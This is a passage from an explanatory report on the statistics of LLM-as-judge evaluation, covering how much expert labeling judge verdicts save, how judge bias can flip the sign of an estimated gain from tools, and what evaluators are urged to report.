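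In experiments with exam questions and chatbot answers, savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Those judges date from 2024, but the proof applies to any judge that meets its conditions. Evaluators can raise the limit by making the judging easier than the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of four. This is another reason to give the judge a verified reference answer or an independent calculation, either of which can make judging easier.

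Judge verdicts may save even less expert labeling when two systems are compared on the same tasks. Two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so their results differ on only a few, and the judge has to grade those correctly. With 80 expert-labeled tasks, adding judge verdicts narrowed Li's intervals by only 5%.

### Measuring the gain from tools

For the model that truly gains 40 points from tools, the methods above would typically give these results. The evaluator has 1,000 judge verdicts and 100 expert grades for each kind of output, and the samples are independent:

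| Method | Estimated gain from tools | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge verdicts only | −10 points | ±4 |
| Judge verdicts plus average expert–judge difference | +40 points | ±14 |
| The same, with the best weights | +40 points | ±11 |
| Expert grades only | +40 points | ±12 |

The estimate based only on the judge's verdicts has the smallest margin of error, but its sign is wrong. More verdicts would shrink the margin further without moving the estimate closer to the truth, because the usual margin of error accounts for random error but not bias.

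An evaluator who trusted that row would conclude that the tools are useless or harmful, and that the model can do at most 68% of the tasks when it can do 80%. A developer might then drop a tool that works. The mistake is more serious in a risk assessment. Bran and colleagues warned in their first preprint that tools like ChemCrow's could also help people misuse a model, but an assessor who relied on the GPT-4 judge would have concluded that the tools added almost nothing.

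A judge with the opposite bias, such as one that accepts any number that seems to come from a database, would exaggerate the gain. An evaluator needs expert grades or ground-truth checks for both kinds of output to tell which way a judge errs.

Recent papers on judge-based scores broadly agree on what evaluators should publish. Fiedler asks them to report the judge's error rates for each system, with confidence intervals, and to state whether the score is raw or corrected. The claim should be weaker if s − f is small or differs clearly between systems. Crayton recommends having the reference raters grade matched cases from both conditions, then reporting how much the automatic scorer changed the difference between the conditions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into the estimate and can use different rates for different kinds of output.

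K-Bench can't yet meet these standards. The confidence intervals that Brueckner and colleagues report reflect only the choice of tasks, and s and f are unknown for all three judges because there are no expert grades.
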